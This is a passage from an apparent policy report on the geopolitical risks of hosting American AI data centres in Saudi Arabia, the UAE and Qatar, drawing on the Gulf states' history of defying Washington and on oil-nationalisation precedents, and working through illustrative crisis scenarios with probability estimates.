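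The two states are also competing to be the region's main centre for AI, as PYMNTS's *Payment Disruptions Hit Saudi-UAE Financial Corridor* notes. Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for Saudi data centres, Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September, while the UAE plans 5 GW of data-centre capacity. Competition can help an American company, which can use one host's offer to negotiate cheaper power or better terms with the other. It becomes a problem if a host makes the company choose between them. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has expected multinationals that want contracts with its state agencies to have their regional headquarters in the kingdom. A similar rule for AI, perhaps reserving state contracts for companies that do their regional computing in Saudi Arabia, would put a company with a large Emirati cluster at a disadvantage.

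Relations improved in the second half of the year. On 21 July the Saudi and Emirati governments' media chiefs issued simultaneous statements about their countries' close ties. On 29 September Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president, made the first visit to Saudi Arabia by a senior Emirati since the rift, according to Al-Monitor's *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026). AGSI also attributes the improvement to the working relationship between the Saudi defence minister, Khalid bin Salman, and Sheikh Tahnoun. This relationship is useful to American companies in Abu Dhabi because Sheikh Tahnoun chairs G42 and so has a personal interest in keeping the border open.

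The improvement may not outlast the renewed fighting between Saudi Arabia and the Houthis, which is its main cause. An analyst quoted in Xinhua's *Gulf recalibrates security amid Saudi-Houthi conflict* (2026) expected only a "limited and selective rapprochement". MEED's *Abu Dhabi mends fences with Riyadh* (2026) found that Emirati leaders still insisted on strategic independence while supporting the kingdom in public. According to Steptoe, more open competition could follow once relations with Iran settle down. Peace would make data centres safer from missiles, but it could also leave the two governments freer to quarrel over oil prices and investment.

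### The alignments of late 2026

Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan in September 2025 and another with Pakistan and Turkey in Mecca on 7 August 2026. Under the second agreement, an armed attack on one country counts as an attack on all three, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, Turkiye and Pakistan sign Makkah joint defense agreement* (2026). Trump welcomed it, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *Trump hails ‘Big, Bold’ Mecca defence pact*, so an American company in the kingdom has no reason to fear losing Washington's approval because of the pact.

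The pact's military value is less certain. Pakistan did not attack Iran after Iranian strikes on Saudi Arabia, despite the 2025 agreement. Analysts in Gulf News' *What to expect from the new Saudi-Turkey-Pakistan deal* (2026) doubted that the new clause would bring Turkey or Pakistan, which have both acted as mediators, into a war with Iran. *Mecca defence alliance* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that in late November the three governments repeated their promise to support Saudi Arabia and said they had made progress on a permanent secretariat. The kingdom has already received a Chinese-made air-defence system under the Pakistani agreement. Extra air defences are more useful to a data centre than a promise to retaliate, though American officials may dislike having Chinese military equipment nearby.

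Qatar has moved closer to the same group. It signed a mutual defence agreement with Turkey in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia, Qatar sign defense cooperation agreement*. It then signed a defence cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, on 1 December according to the newspaper, or on 30 November according to Pavithran (2026) in *Saudi Arabia, Qatar sign defence cooperation agreement*. The announcements mention closer coordination but no duty to defend each other, so the agreement adds little protection against Iran. It does give Saudi Arabia, which closed its border with Qatar in 2017, a reason to keep the border open, which is useful to an American owner in Qatar. Turkey took Qatar's side in that dispute and now has defence agreements with both countries, so it would be a natural mediator in another.

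The UAE is outside the Mecca pact and stayed out of a 14-state naval coalition that Saudi Arabia launched in July to protect Red Sea shipping. It has relied more on Israel, with which it established relations in 2020 under the Abraham Accords. During the war, Israel gave it Iron Dome air-defence batteries, a surveillance system and reportedly a version of its Iron Beam laser, according to Steptoe. Of these arrangements, the one with Israel has done the most to protect data centres, because the equipment can shoot down the drones and rockets that threaten sites in Abu Dhabi.

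The Israeli equipment also exposes the UAE politically. Saudi Arabia suspects Israel of wanting weak neighbours and the UAE of sharing that aim, according to the Moshe Dayan Center, a research institute at Tel Aviv University. When Israel recognised Somaliland, a breakaway region of Somalia, in December 2025, Saudi Arabia condemned the decision and the UAE did not, according to the Gulf International Forum. Iran can cite the equipment as another reason to attack the UAE. If Israel ran short of interceptors in a war of its own, it would presumably supply its own cities first.

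### Where a quarrel would cost an owner most

A regional dispute could cause an American owner the largest losses in Qatar, smaller losses in the UAE and the smallest in Saudi Arabia, assuming clusters of the same size.

Qatar is the most exposed of the three to regional rivalries because Saudi Arabia can close its only land border, ships can reach its ports only through the Strait of Hormuz, and its neighbours blockaded it in 2017. Another blockade is probably less likely now than at any time since then, but it would severely damage an unfinished project.

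The UAE is more likely than Qatar to be in a quarrel, since its differences with Saudi Arabia over Yemen, Sudan, oil and Israel are mostly unresolved. A quarrel would probably do less harm there than in Qatar, because the UAE can trade through Oman and its own eastern ports. The likely effects are late deliveries and blocked payments. The worst case for an owner in the UAE is a successful campaign in Washington to restrict the country's access to chips, which would do more harm than any road closure. The UAE currently has far more American compute at stake than Qatar, so the total loss from a quarrel could be larger even if the damage to each cluster were smaller.

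Saudi Arabia has coasts on two seas and land borders with seven countries, so no neighbour could cut it off. Its involvement in Yemen draws Houthi fire, and its customs officers can delay parts coming from Dubai, but in regional disputes the kingdom is usually the one that closes the border. That could still hurt a company with sites in both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because one country might hold up equipment bound for the other.

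Reopening the Strait of Hormuz would reduce Qatar's disadvantage. Heavy equipment could again arrive by sea from Oman, and a data centre owner there could withstand a border closure much as the country did in 2017.

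## When each state has defied Washington

Only the host government can order a data centre to stop work, and critics who expect a Gulf government to do so often cite its record of defying the United States. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all have such a record, but it includes several kinds of behaviour, and Washington asked for some of the actions that critics cite.

### What counts as defiance

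Defiance means knowingly refusing a clear American request in a way that harms American interests. In 2014 the UAE bombed militias in Libya without telling the United States. The strikes annoyed American officials but were not defiance, because nobody had asked the UAE not to carry them out.

Hedging becomes defiance only when Washington asks a state to give up a tie to a rival and the state refuses. A state that turns down an American offer because of its conditions is bargaining rather than defying Washington. The two can be hard to tell apart when the conditions include a demand Washington would have made anyway. Contacts with American enemies don't count as defiance if Washington asked for them.

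Because Washington and a chip owner can want different things, a host's defiance may sometimes help the owner.

### Saudi Arabia: oil and air bases

Saudi Arabia stopped all oil shipments to the United States on 20 October 1973, after President Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in aid to Israel during its war with Egypt and Syria. Abu Dhabi and Qatar joined the embargo, but Saudi Arabia was by far the largest exporter of the three, and Washington spent the next five months trying to persuade King Faisal to end it.

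Harold Saunders, a National Security Council official, recorded the Saudi replies in *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo* (1974). The king first insisted that Israel withdraw to its 1967 borders, but by January he seemed ready to settle for the first Israeli pullback in Egypt. On 20 January a Saudi minister told the US ambassador that the kingdom would lift the embargo whatever other Arab states thought. The next day the oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said the other states had to ratify the decision. On 3 February the Saudis added a new condition, an Israeli pullback in Syria.

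The embargo ended in March without that last condition, but Washington had made concessions too. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger at first threatened to do nothing for an Arab-Israeli settlement until oil shipments resumed. The historian McFarland (2012) reviewed the American documents and found that the administration ended up negotiating the wording of Nixon's State of the Union address with the Saudis. Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo* also credits an American offer of new weapons to the kingdom with helping to end the embargo.

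The treatment of Aramco, the company that produced Saudi oil, matters most to a chip owner. Four American companies still owned 75 percent of it when the Saudi government ordered it to enforce the embargo against their own country. Aramco had to certify that each barrel reached an approved destination, according to Marine Link's *A History of U.S. Oil Export Controls* (2014). Senator Henry Jackson called Aramco's obedience a "flagrant case of corporate disloyalty". Its chief executive, Frank Jungers, said the company had acted "under threat of complete nationalization", according to Aramco's official history, *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024).

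The king did let Aramco supply some fuel to the US Navy, but the arrangement broke down in January after Jungers mentioned the secret order to Saudi officials who were not supposed to know of it. Yamani then denied that the order existed. The US ambassador, Akins, learned this from Yamani and complained that Aramco had not told the embassy about the decision (*Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*, 1974). An American company had followed its host government's orders against its own government, then kept its own government poorly informed.

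Saudi Arabia had also used Aramco's owners as lobbyists. In May 1973 Faisal threatened to nationalise the company unless American policy changed, and its four owners began a six-month campaign against US support for Israel, according to Senate testimony reported in JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal's Order* (1974). McMurray describes Jungers' meetings with 38 American chief executives more gently, as an effort to promote a more balanced policy. In both accounts, Jungers reported back to the king or acted on his wishes.

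The limits on American air bases did less damage. In August 1996 Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Jordan refused to let the United States attack Iraq from their territory after Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish town of Irbil. The Americans used cruise missiles from ships and long-range bombers instead. Early in 1998 Saudi Arabia again withheld permission, this time for limited strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Access Issue* (1998) cites reports that the Saudis would have supported a serious attack on Saddam Hussein but feared that a small one would leave him in power and vengeful. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the US Air Force, so it had reason to play down the problem. Still, Saudi Arabia gave a similar reason for refusing Project Freedom in 2026.

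Saudi Arabia allowed more during the 2003 invasion of Iraq than its public position suggested. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reported at the time that Saudi Arabia had closed its bases and airspace to strike aircraft but allowed tanker, surveillance and rescue flights. A year later, Saudi and American officials told the Associated Press that the royal family had let aircraft launch attacks from three Saudi bases and let thousands of soldiers stage operations into Iraq, according to The Washington Times (2004).

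American forces left soon afterwards. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the departure a "mutual agreement", according to Garamone's *U.S. aircraft leaving Saudi Arabian base* (2003). Saudi restrictions were one reason, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *SAUDI ARABIA* (2005) also lists terrorism and public resentment of the troops. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Short, Strange Life of PSAB* (2012) reports that Richard Murphy, a former US ambassador to the kingdom, expected American airmen to get operations approved more easily in Qatar, where the command centre was moving.

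The clearest modern refusal came in October 2022, when Saudi Arabia rejected the Biden administration's request for a one-month delay to an OPEC+ decision on cutting oil output. The delay would have put off the decision until after the US congressional elections. OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes Russia, then cut its output targets by 2 million barrels a day. The White House confirmed the request and said the cut would help Russia pay for its war in Ukraine (Fabian, 2022, *Saudi Arabia coerced OPEC+ members to cut oil production, says Biden admin*). The Saudis said they wanted to keep the market stable. By early December oil was cheaper than before the cut, which makes their economic argument look better than it did at the time.

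President Biden promised consequences and then dropped the idea, which ABC 17 News' *There is only so much patience one can have* describes as a significant reversal. By the following June, Washington had made no visible progress on Saudi output, according to The Hill's *US plays nice despite Saudis flexing oil power* (2023). Argus Media noted that American officials had reportedly asked other Gulf members of the group for the same delay, so the UAE may have refused too. The White House said more than one member felt coerced by Saudi Arabia, but it did not name them.

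### The UAE: Huawei, a port and Sudan

In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 50 F-35 fighters, along with drones and munitions, for about $23 billion. The Biden administration then wanted the UAE to remove Huawei equipment from its telephone network, because American officials feared that China could use the network to gather information about the aircraft. According to press reports, the UAE said it would need more time and an affordable replacement. That December it suspended the talks, citing cost and limits on how it could use the jets.

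The UAE's refusal to remove Huawei from its network was mostly bargaining, since it gave up the aircraft rather than accept the terms. But Washington would have wanted Huawei out even without a sale, and the UAE knowingly refused. It later accepted a narrower version of the demand when G42 removed its own Huawei equipment to get American chips. The UAE made a concession for AI chips that it had not made for fighters, though a company's servers are much easier to replace than a national telephone network.

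In 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that China was secretly building a military facility at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi. The UAE stopped the work after visits from US officials. Anwar Gargash, the presidential adviser, said the UAE had acted because of American concerns but that the site was not military. In 2023 The Washington Post reported from leaked intelligence documents that construction had apparently resumed about a year after it stopped. If the documents were right, the UAE went back on its concession to Washington. The UAE denied having any plan to host a Chinese base.

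Sudan is a similar case, with far worse consequences for people there. American officials have pressed the UAE to stop arming the Rapid Support Forces, which the US government accused of genocide in January 2025. The UAE denies arming them. In December 2024 the White House told Congress that the UAE had assured it that no weapons were going to the group. A month later Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs said, based on what the administration had told them, that the UAE was still supplying weapons. Washington sanctioned several companies in the UAE linked to the group but did not penalise the Emirati government.

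If the accusations are true, the state defied Washington while denying that it had, which would worry a chip owner more than Saudi Arabia's open refusal. A company can respond to an open refusal, but it might not know for months that a host was copying data or letting someone else use its machines.

### Qatar: Hamas, Iran and Al Jazeera

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, has had a political office in Doha since 2012. Qatar's ambassador in Washington wrote in 2023 that the Obama administration had asked for the office so that it could communicate indirectly with Hamas. Qatar later used its access to Hamas to help free hostages, including two Americans in October 2023, and President Biden thanked Qatar.

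Washington changed its request in November 2024, when American officials said they had told Qatar that Hamas's leaders were no longer welcome after the group rejected another hostage proposal. Qatar suspended its mediation and said the negotiators had left Doha, but added that Hamas's office there had not closed permanently. The negotiators were back by January 2025 for ceasefire talks that both Biden and Trump supported. Qatar complied only loosely, but this was hardly defiance, since Washington still needed a channel to Hamas.

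Qatar's ties with Iran fit the definition even less well, because there is no well-documented American demand that Qatar break them off. The two countries share the world's largest gas field, and Qatar restored full diplomatic relations with Tehran during the 2017 blockade. In 2023 the United States relied on those ties to arrange a prisoner exchange, in which $6 billion of frozen Iranian money moved to banks in Doha for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said they had an understanding with Qatar to stop Iran from using the money.

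This is one of the few cases in which a host held valuable foreign property during a crisis. Qatar sided with Washington against the owner, Iran, despite wanting good relations with it. That could reassure an American company whose aims match its government's. But if Washington told Qatar to block a company's cluster, the company should expect Qatar to comply.

Al Jazeera, Qatar's state-funded television network, is the strongest case of Qatari defiance. In October 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell asked the emir to rein in its coverage, which included statements by Osama bin Laden. The emir publicly refused, citing press freedom. American officials complained again during the Iraq war, and in October 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly asked Qatar to soften the network's coverage of Gaza. Qatar has kept the network open throughout, though it has occasionally made small concessions.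 In a leaked embassy cable from 2005, for example, the network's director is described as agreeing to remove some images that American officials disliked.

| Case | American request | Answer | Cost to Washington | Whether the state later gave way, and what moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia: oil embargo, 1973–74 | Resume shipments | Refused for five months | Fuel shortages, including for US forces | Yes, after an Israeli pullback in Egypt and an American arms offer |
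| Saudi Arabia: air bases, 1996–2003 | Allow strikes on Iraq | Refused in 1996 and 1998 | Weaker strikes and a move to Qatar | Largely, in secret, for a war that would remove Saddam Hussein |
| Saudi Arabia: oil cut, 2022 | Wait one month | Refused | A public rebuff; more oil revenue for Russia, according to the White House | No |
| UAE: Huawei, 2021 | Remove it from the telephone network | Refused and suspended F-35 talks | A lost sale and continued spying risk | Partly; G42 dropped Huawei to get chips |
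| UAE: Khalifa Port, 2021 | Stop building the suspected Chinese facility | Stopped, then reportedly resumed | A possible Chinese foothold near US forces | At first, under direct American pressure |
| UAE: Sudan | Stop arming the Rapid Support Forces | Denied arming them | A longer war, if the accusations are true | No reliable sign |
| Qatar: Hamas office | Host it in 2012; expel its leaders in 2024 | Agreed, then partly complied | Small, since Washington used the channel | Leaders left for a time after Hamas rejected a hostage deal |
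| Qatar: Iran | No clear request to break ties; block $6 billion in 2023 | Blocked it | None | No refusal to reverse |
| Qatar: Al Jazeera | Soften its coverage | Refused | Hostile coverage during wars | Slightly, after repeated complaints |

### How the three states took over their oil

The takeover of the oil industry in the 1970s is a closer precedent, because most of these cases did not involve American property. Foreign companies had built the wells, pipelines and ports under long contracts with the rulers. By 1971 Algeria and Libya were seizing foreign oil operations. Yamani proposed a gentler alternative called "participation", in which a government bought a share of the company and let the foreigners keep running it.

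Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi signed an oil participation agreement in December 1972, and Qatar signed the following month. Each government was to begin with a 25 percent stake and reach 51 percent by 1982. Saudi Arabia paid more than $500 million for its first share, according to Time's *OIL*. War and the embargo then helped push the price of Saudi oil from $3.01 a barrel in October 1973 to $11.65 in January 1974. That year, all three governments dropped the schedule and raised their stakes to 60 percent.

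| | Saudi Arabia | Abu Dhabi | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1973 | 1973 | 1973 |
| 60 percent | 1974 | 1974 | 1974 |
| Full ownership | 1980 | Stopped at 60 percent in its main fields | 1976–77 |
| Payment | Based on book value | Based on book value | Negotiated with the companies |
| American companies afterwards | Ran operations and sold much of the oil for years | Kept a minority share | Stayed under service contracts; returned as gas partners in the 1990s |

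Abu Dhabi was the most generous to foreign owners, letting ExxonMobil keep a share of the emirate's main onshore fields until the 75-year concession expired in 2014. Saudi Arabia took full ownership, but gradually and with compensation, and it kept Aramco's American staff because it needed them. The kingdom did not set up a state company to formally replace the old consortium until 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role*. Qatar completed its takeover first.

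The payments were less generous than they sound because book value is what a company paid for its equipment minus depreciation, and it excludes the oil still in the ground. Under the same formula, an AI company that spent $20 billion on chips and wrote them off evenly over five years would receive $12 billion after two years. During a takeoff, with no replacements for sale, that would fall far short of the company's loss.

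Washington did little to stop the takeovers. McFarland found that American officials accepted participation as an alternative to hostile nationalisation and stepped in only to make sure the companies received adequate compensation. They cared more about a steady supply of oil than about who owned Aramco. A president might likewise accept the takeover of a data centre, provided the host paid for it and American users kept some access.

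### Foreign investors since then

There is no well-known case since the 1970s of any of the three states seizing a large American business without payment, but their records still differ in ways that matter to an investor.

Saudi Arabia has long been wary of international arbitration. In 1958 a tribunal ruled for Aramco against a Saudi deal that gave the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis priority in carrying the kingdom's oil. The government accepted the result, but in 1963 it barred its agencies from going to arbitration without high-level approval. When it joined the World Bank's system for investment disputes in 1980, it excluded disputes over oil and acts of sovereignty. The government could describe an emergency order to a data centre as an act of sovereignty.

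Two later Saudi cases are more worrying. In November 2017 the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in a Riyadh hotel, in what the government called a campaign against corruption. They later said they had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements. Nearly all the targets were Saudis, so the case is weak evidence of how the kingdom would treat an American company, but it does show how fast the state can take property when the crown prince wants it to. In the second case, Saudi Arabia barred the Qatari sports broadcaster beIN during the blockade of Qatar, so a foreign company lost its Saudi business because of a quarrel between governments. Meanwhile, a pirate channel sold beIN's programmes to Saudi viewers, and in 2020 a World Trade Organization panel faulted Saudi Arabia for failing to bring criminal proceedings against the pirates.

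The UAE has faced few known claims from foreign investors under investment treaties. Its worst shock to foreign lenders came in 2009, when the state-owned group Dubai World asked to delay debt payments. Dubai negotiated new terms with the creditors and set up a special tribunal for disputes. The UAE came closer to using a foreign asset as leverage in 2010. After Canada refused more landing rights to Emirati airlines, the UAE made Canadian forces leave a base near Dubai that supplied their troops in Afghanistan. It could use a data centre in a similar way during a dispute over chips.

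Qatar has relied on American companies to build its gas industry and has generally let their contracts run to the end. When the partnership for its first gas export project ended in 2021, the state took over the shares of ExxonMobil and the other foreign partners, which remained partners in other Qatari projects. This is a good record, but gas companies bring technology and customers that Qatar still wants, and its AI industry is too new to provide evidence of how the state treats a partner it no longer needs.

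### From oil to data centres

The motives behind the refusals are a better guide to future behavior than their number. Saudi Arabia has had more chances to refuse because it has more oil and territory than the others, so Washington asks more of it. Three cases per state are also too few for a precise forecast, and rulers who died decades ago made some of the decisions.

Most of the American plans that Saudi Arabia refused would have exposed it to retaliation, cost it oil revenue or turned Arab opinion against it. The same motives, which also applied to the 2026 refusals of base access, could apply to a data centre that took on military work. They could also return if an Arab-Israeli war made American AI companies very unpopular.

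Aramco's experience in 1973 is the most important precedent. Just by threatening to seize the company, Saudi Arabia made its American managers enforce Saudi policy against the United States, while the owners kept their shares and most of their profits. A host could likewise leave an AI company's chips in place and the site working, but take control from the owner by telling the company to stop serving the Pentagon or to lobby for more chip exports.

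In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how investors lose bargaining power once they have built something they cannot take away. Oilfields fitted this description well because the companies had already found the oil and drilled the wells, and the host owned the oil. Chips fit it less well in normal times because they age quickly and the host needs new ones from America. An AI takeoff would make chips more like oilfields in 1973, and contracts signed before it might last no longer than the participation schedule did.

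American leniency increases this risk. Washington offered Saudi Arabia arms at the end of the embargo and did not punish it for the 2022 oil cut. It made the UAE a Major Defense Partner while members of Congress were accusing the country of arming a militia in Sudan. A 1962 US law requires the president to suspend foreign aid to countries that expropriate American property without fair compensation, but rich Gulf states need little aid. The threat to withhold chips is a stronger deterrent, at least for the UAE.

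On this record, Saudi Arabia is the most likely of the three to defy Washington openly, and Qatar is the least likely. The UAE is the hardest to judge because its most serious suspected cases involve denials. Agreeing in advance on what the chips may be used for is therefore most important in Saudi Arabia. In the UAE, an American company would need its own way to check what happens inside the building. In Qatar, it would need to consider that its host might obey Washington even when the company wanted it to refuse.

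## Three crises worked through

Which host is safest depends on the emergency. For example, Qatar's readiness to follow Washington helps an American company only while Washington supports that company. Americans disagree about Gulf hosting in large part because they worry about different emergencies.

### The debate over Gulf hosting

The case for building in the Gulf starts with the difficulty of finding American communities that will accept data centres. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Polling by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months.

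Local opposition delays data centres, and a long delay can cost more than a sharp rise in electricity prices. *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, models the finances of data centres in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia or Qatar. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site $543 million, more than 5 percent of its lifetime value, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Before the war, the UAE was the fastest of the ten, taking about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, partly because Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. But the UAE's lead is small, and a delay of a year and a half caused by the war would drop it to fourth place.

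The Trump administration adds a strategic argument. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, defended the UAE to Congress in February as an "incredibly important partner" and investor, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Chip sales also give Washington some influence over whom Gulf companies work with. The administration's best evidence is G42, which gave up Huawei to get American technology. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) says the sales have turned some Gulf AI companies towards American partners, but calls the shift fragile because Chinese networks and data centres in the region are still running.

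Supporters of the UAE go further and call it the most proven partner. Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the Iran war began, pointing to the trade benefits India had gained as a Major Defense Partner, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Their best argument is that the UAE has already suffered for its ties to Washington, since it took more Iranian fire than either neighbour and kept building. This is good evidence of how the UAE behaves when it and the United States have the same enemy, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in a dispute between them. Relations were strained even during the war. Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with Washington before the July export rule, partly because infighting in the administration had held up promised chips, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf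 AI a Lifeline*.

Security critics expect the UAE to become "a backdoor for China", a phrase from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by The Edge Singapore. McGuire also argues that sending chips to the Gulf worsens a severe shortage in the United States and slows building there. Chips sent to Abu Dhabi are a loss to American sites that have the electricity to run them, but if those sites lack electricity, the chips might otherwise have sat in a warehouse. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is his company's biggest problem. This favours the Gulf, though that could change as new American power plants open.

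Other analysts would keep the most important work in the United States or in allied democracies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy want Washington to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, and to build mainly with dependable allies. They argue that a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline, much as oil exporters do with oil. They also argue that the United States should not move its AI to one danger zone after spending heavily to bring chip-making home from another.

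Before the war, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, took a middle position, recommending continued partnership with the UAE and Saudi Arabia but with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from a project funded by Google's charitable arm, proposes choosing data center locations by type of work. Answering users' questions is faster from a nearby site, whereas a company can train a model almost anywhere. This suggests using Gulf sites to serve customers and training the most advanced models in the United States.

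This division would be hard to maintain in a takeoff, because a company in a race would want to move its Gulf chips from serving customers to research, which the rule would forbid.

### A rough calculation

An owner can use its compute only if the host stays willing, the owner keeps control and the site works. The chance of all three is:

chance usable = chance the host stays willing × chance the owner keeps control, given a willing host × chance the site works, given both

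The second and third chances are conditional because the three are connected. A host that had turned against the owner would probably stop defending the site too, and making the chances conditional avoids counting that failure twice. Even if each chance is 90 percent, the compute has only a 73 percent chance of staying usable, because the three are multiplied.

In the cases below, "usable" means that for 90 days of a crisis the owner can run the work it chooses on most of its chips. Each host has a finished cluster of the same size. American operators run the clusters in Abu Dhabi and Doha, and Humain's staff run the one at Neom. The percentages are illustrative judgements, not measurements. The main result is the product of the midpoints of three ranges, and the figures in brackets are the products of the three lowest and the three highest values. Differences of a few points mean little,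 but the calculation shows which assumption a ranking of the hosts depends on.

### Case 1: Beijing demands neutrality

China blockades Taiwan, and an American AI company with clusters in the Gulf starts helping the Pentagon plan a response. Beijing tells the three hosts that it will treat any country whose data centres support the American military as a party to the conflict. It will accept the clusters continuing commercial work but demands that they stop anything that helps the US armed forces, including training more capable models.

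This demand is more dangerous to the owner than an order to close, because a host could accept it and still claim to have kept its promises to Washington. A blockade of Taiwan would also weaken the American response. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so for some months Washington would have few new ones to offer or withhold. It would still supply the hosts' interceptors but would want many of them for the Pacific.

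The UAE would probably keep the cluster running and privately ask the company to move its military work elsewhere. Saudi Arabia would be more likely to insist on the move, and Humain's staff could enforce it. Qatar would probably side with Washington unless Beijing could get its gas tankers through the Strait of Hormuz.

The hosts may also need American AI companies less than they need American chips. The Week describes powerful, cheap Chinese models that anyone can download as a new problem for a strategy built on chip sales. If an American company withdrew its models in protest, the host could run a Chinese one on whatever chips it controlled. Quality would drop somewhat, since the best of these models are some months behind, but the host's ministries and banks could keep working.

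The owner's best option is to move its military work to the United States before Beijing makes any demand. That would leave only the dispute over advanced training, which the owner could settle beforehand by listing in its contract the uses the host accepts. The owner could also threaten to stop updating the models that the host's agencies use. Suing the host would take too long to help.

| Host | Stays willing | Owner keeps control | Site works | Compute usable |
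|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 80–90% | 85–95% | 85–95% | 69% (58–81%) |
| Qatar | 85–95% | 85–95% | 75–90% | 67% (54–81%) |
| Saudi Arabia | 70–85% | 65–85% | 85–95% | 52% (39–69%) |

Qatar has the highest figure for willingness because it depends most on American protection, but it would have the most trouble getting parts with the strait largely closed. If the strait reopened and the chance of the site working rose to 90 percent, Qatar's result would be 73 percent, ahead of the UAE's. If Beijing arranged the reopening in return for neutrality, Qatar's willingness might fall to 60 percent and its result to 49 percent, below Saudi Arabia's.

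In this case the UAE ranks first, Qatar second and Saudi Arabia third. The UAE leads narrowly because it has ports outside the strait and strong reasons to refuse China. Saudi Arabia is last because it buys more from China than it could quickly replace, and because its own company would probably run the machines.

### Case 2: a regional war with data centres as targets

Talks with Iran collapse, the United States resumes heavy bombing, and Iran carries out its November threat to attack data centres linked to American companies. A data centre's owner asks the host country for air defences, fuel, water and permission to fly engineers in. Iran offers to spare any country that switches the American machines off.

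A host would have little reason to trust that offer. On 7 March 2026 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised to the Gulf states and said Iran would stop attacking neighbours that did not attack it. The Revolutionary Guards then warned that American bases and interests across the region could still be targets. Within hours the UAE reported drones aimed at Al Dhafra and Qatar reported intercepting a missile attack, according to The Soufan Center's *Gulf States Caught in the Crossfire of War with Iran* (2026). A government that gave up an American cluster in return for safety might still be attacked, and might receive no more chips.

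The hosts' patience with Washington is a greater worry. Gulf officials complained in March that the United States had not warned them of the war or defended them enough. Nakhoul (2026), citing Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts in *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*, reported that by June their confidence in American protection was "deeply shaken". The Soufan Center also cites a Gulf official who told the Financial Times that several governments were checking whether they could invoke force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of events beyond its control. A state-owned landlord could use such a clause to stop supplying power to a data centre without paying damages. An owner can reduce this risk before signing by limiting the clause to periods when the landlord cannot deliver.

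Companies have not abandoned the region. Nvidia said in October that its plans there "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). But Nvidia mainly sells chips, and most of the risk passes to the buyer on delivery.

Taking the chips out once the war had begun would be very difficult. At about 2 kW per chip and 72 chips to a two-ton rack, a 200 MW cluster would fill roughly 1,400 racks weighing some 2,500 tonnes. The chips would be out of use during the weeks crews needed to disconnect the equipment and during the airlift, which would take about 25 flights by large cargo aircraft from airports that might be closed.

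Separating military from commercial work is easier. Defense.info argues that combining the two in one facility becomes a liability once the facility contributes meaningfully to military activity. Separation would not end the danger, because Iran has also threatened data centres simply for being American investments. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of compute.

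| Host | Stays willing | Owner keeps control | Site works | Compute usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia (Neom) | 75–90% | 65–85% | 70–90% | 50% (34–69%) |
| UAE | 90–95% | 85–95% | 40–70% | 46% (31–63%) |
| Qatar | 75–90% | 85–95% | 35–65% | 37% (22–56%) |

Saudi Arabia ranks first because it is farthest from Iran. The UAE would be the most willing host, but its willingness would not protect data centers from drones, so it ranks second. Qatar ranks third because it is as close to Iran as the UAE and has fewer ways to replace lost power or equipment.

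Saudi Arabia's lead would disappear if the chance of the Neom site working fell below about 74 percent, which a full Houthi war against the kingdom could easily cause. It would also disappear if the company used the cluster to plan strikes on Iran. Saudi Arabia refused to let American aircraft support a naval escort mission in May. If the chance that it would host such work were 50 percent, the result would drop to 30 percent. American operators at Neom could raise the owner's chance of keeping control to 90 percent and the result to 59 percent.

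An owner could also split its chips between Abu Dhabi and Neom. If the two sites failed independently, the chance that at least one stayed usable would be about 73 percent. The true figure would be lower because the same war would threaten both sites, but having half the chips usable would still be worth much more than having none.

### Case 3: Washington falls out with the company

In the first two cases, the company and the US government want the same thing from the host. But the US government can also stop a company from using its compute.

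At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

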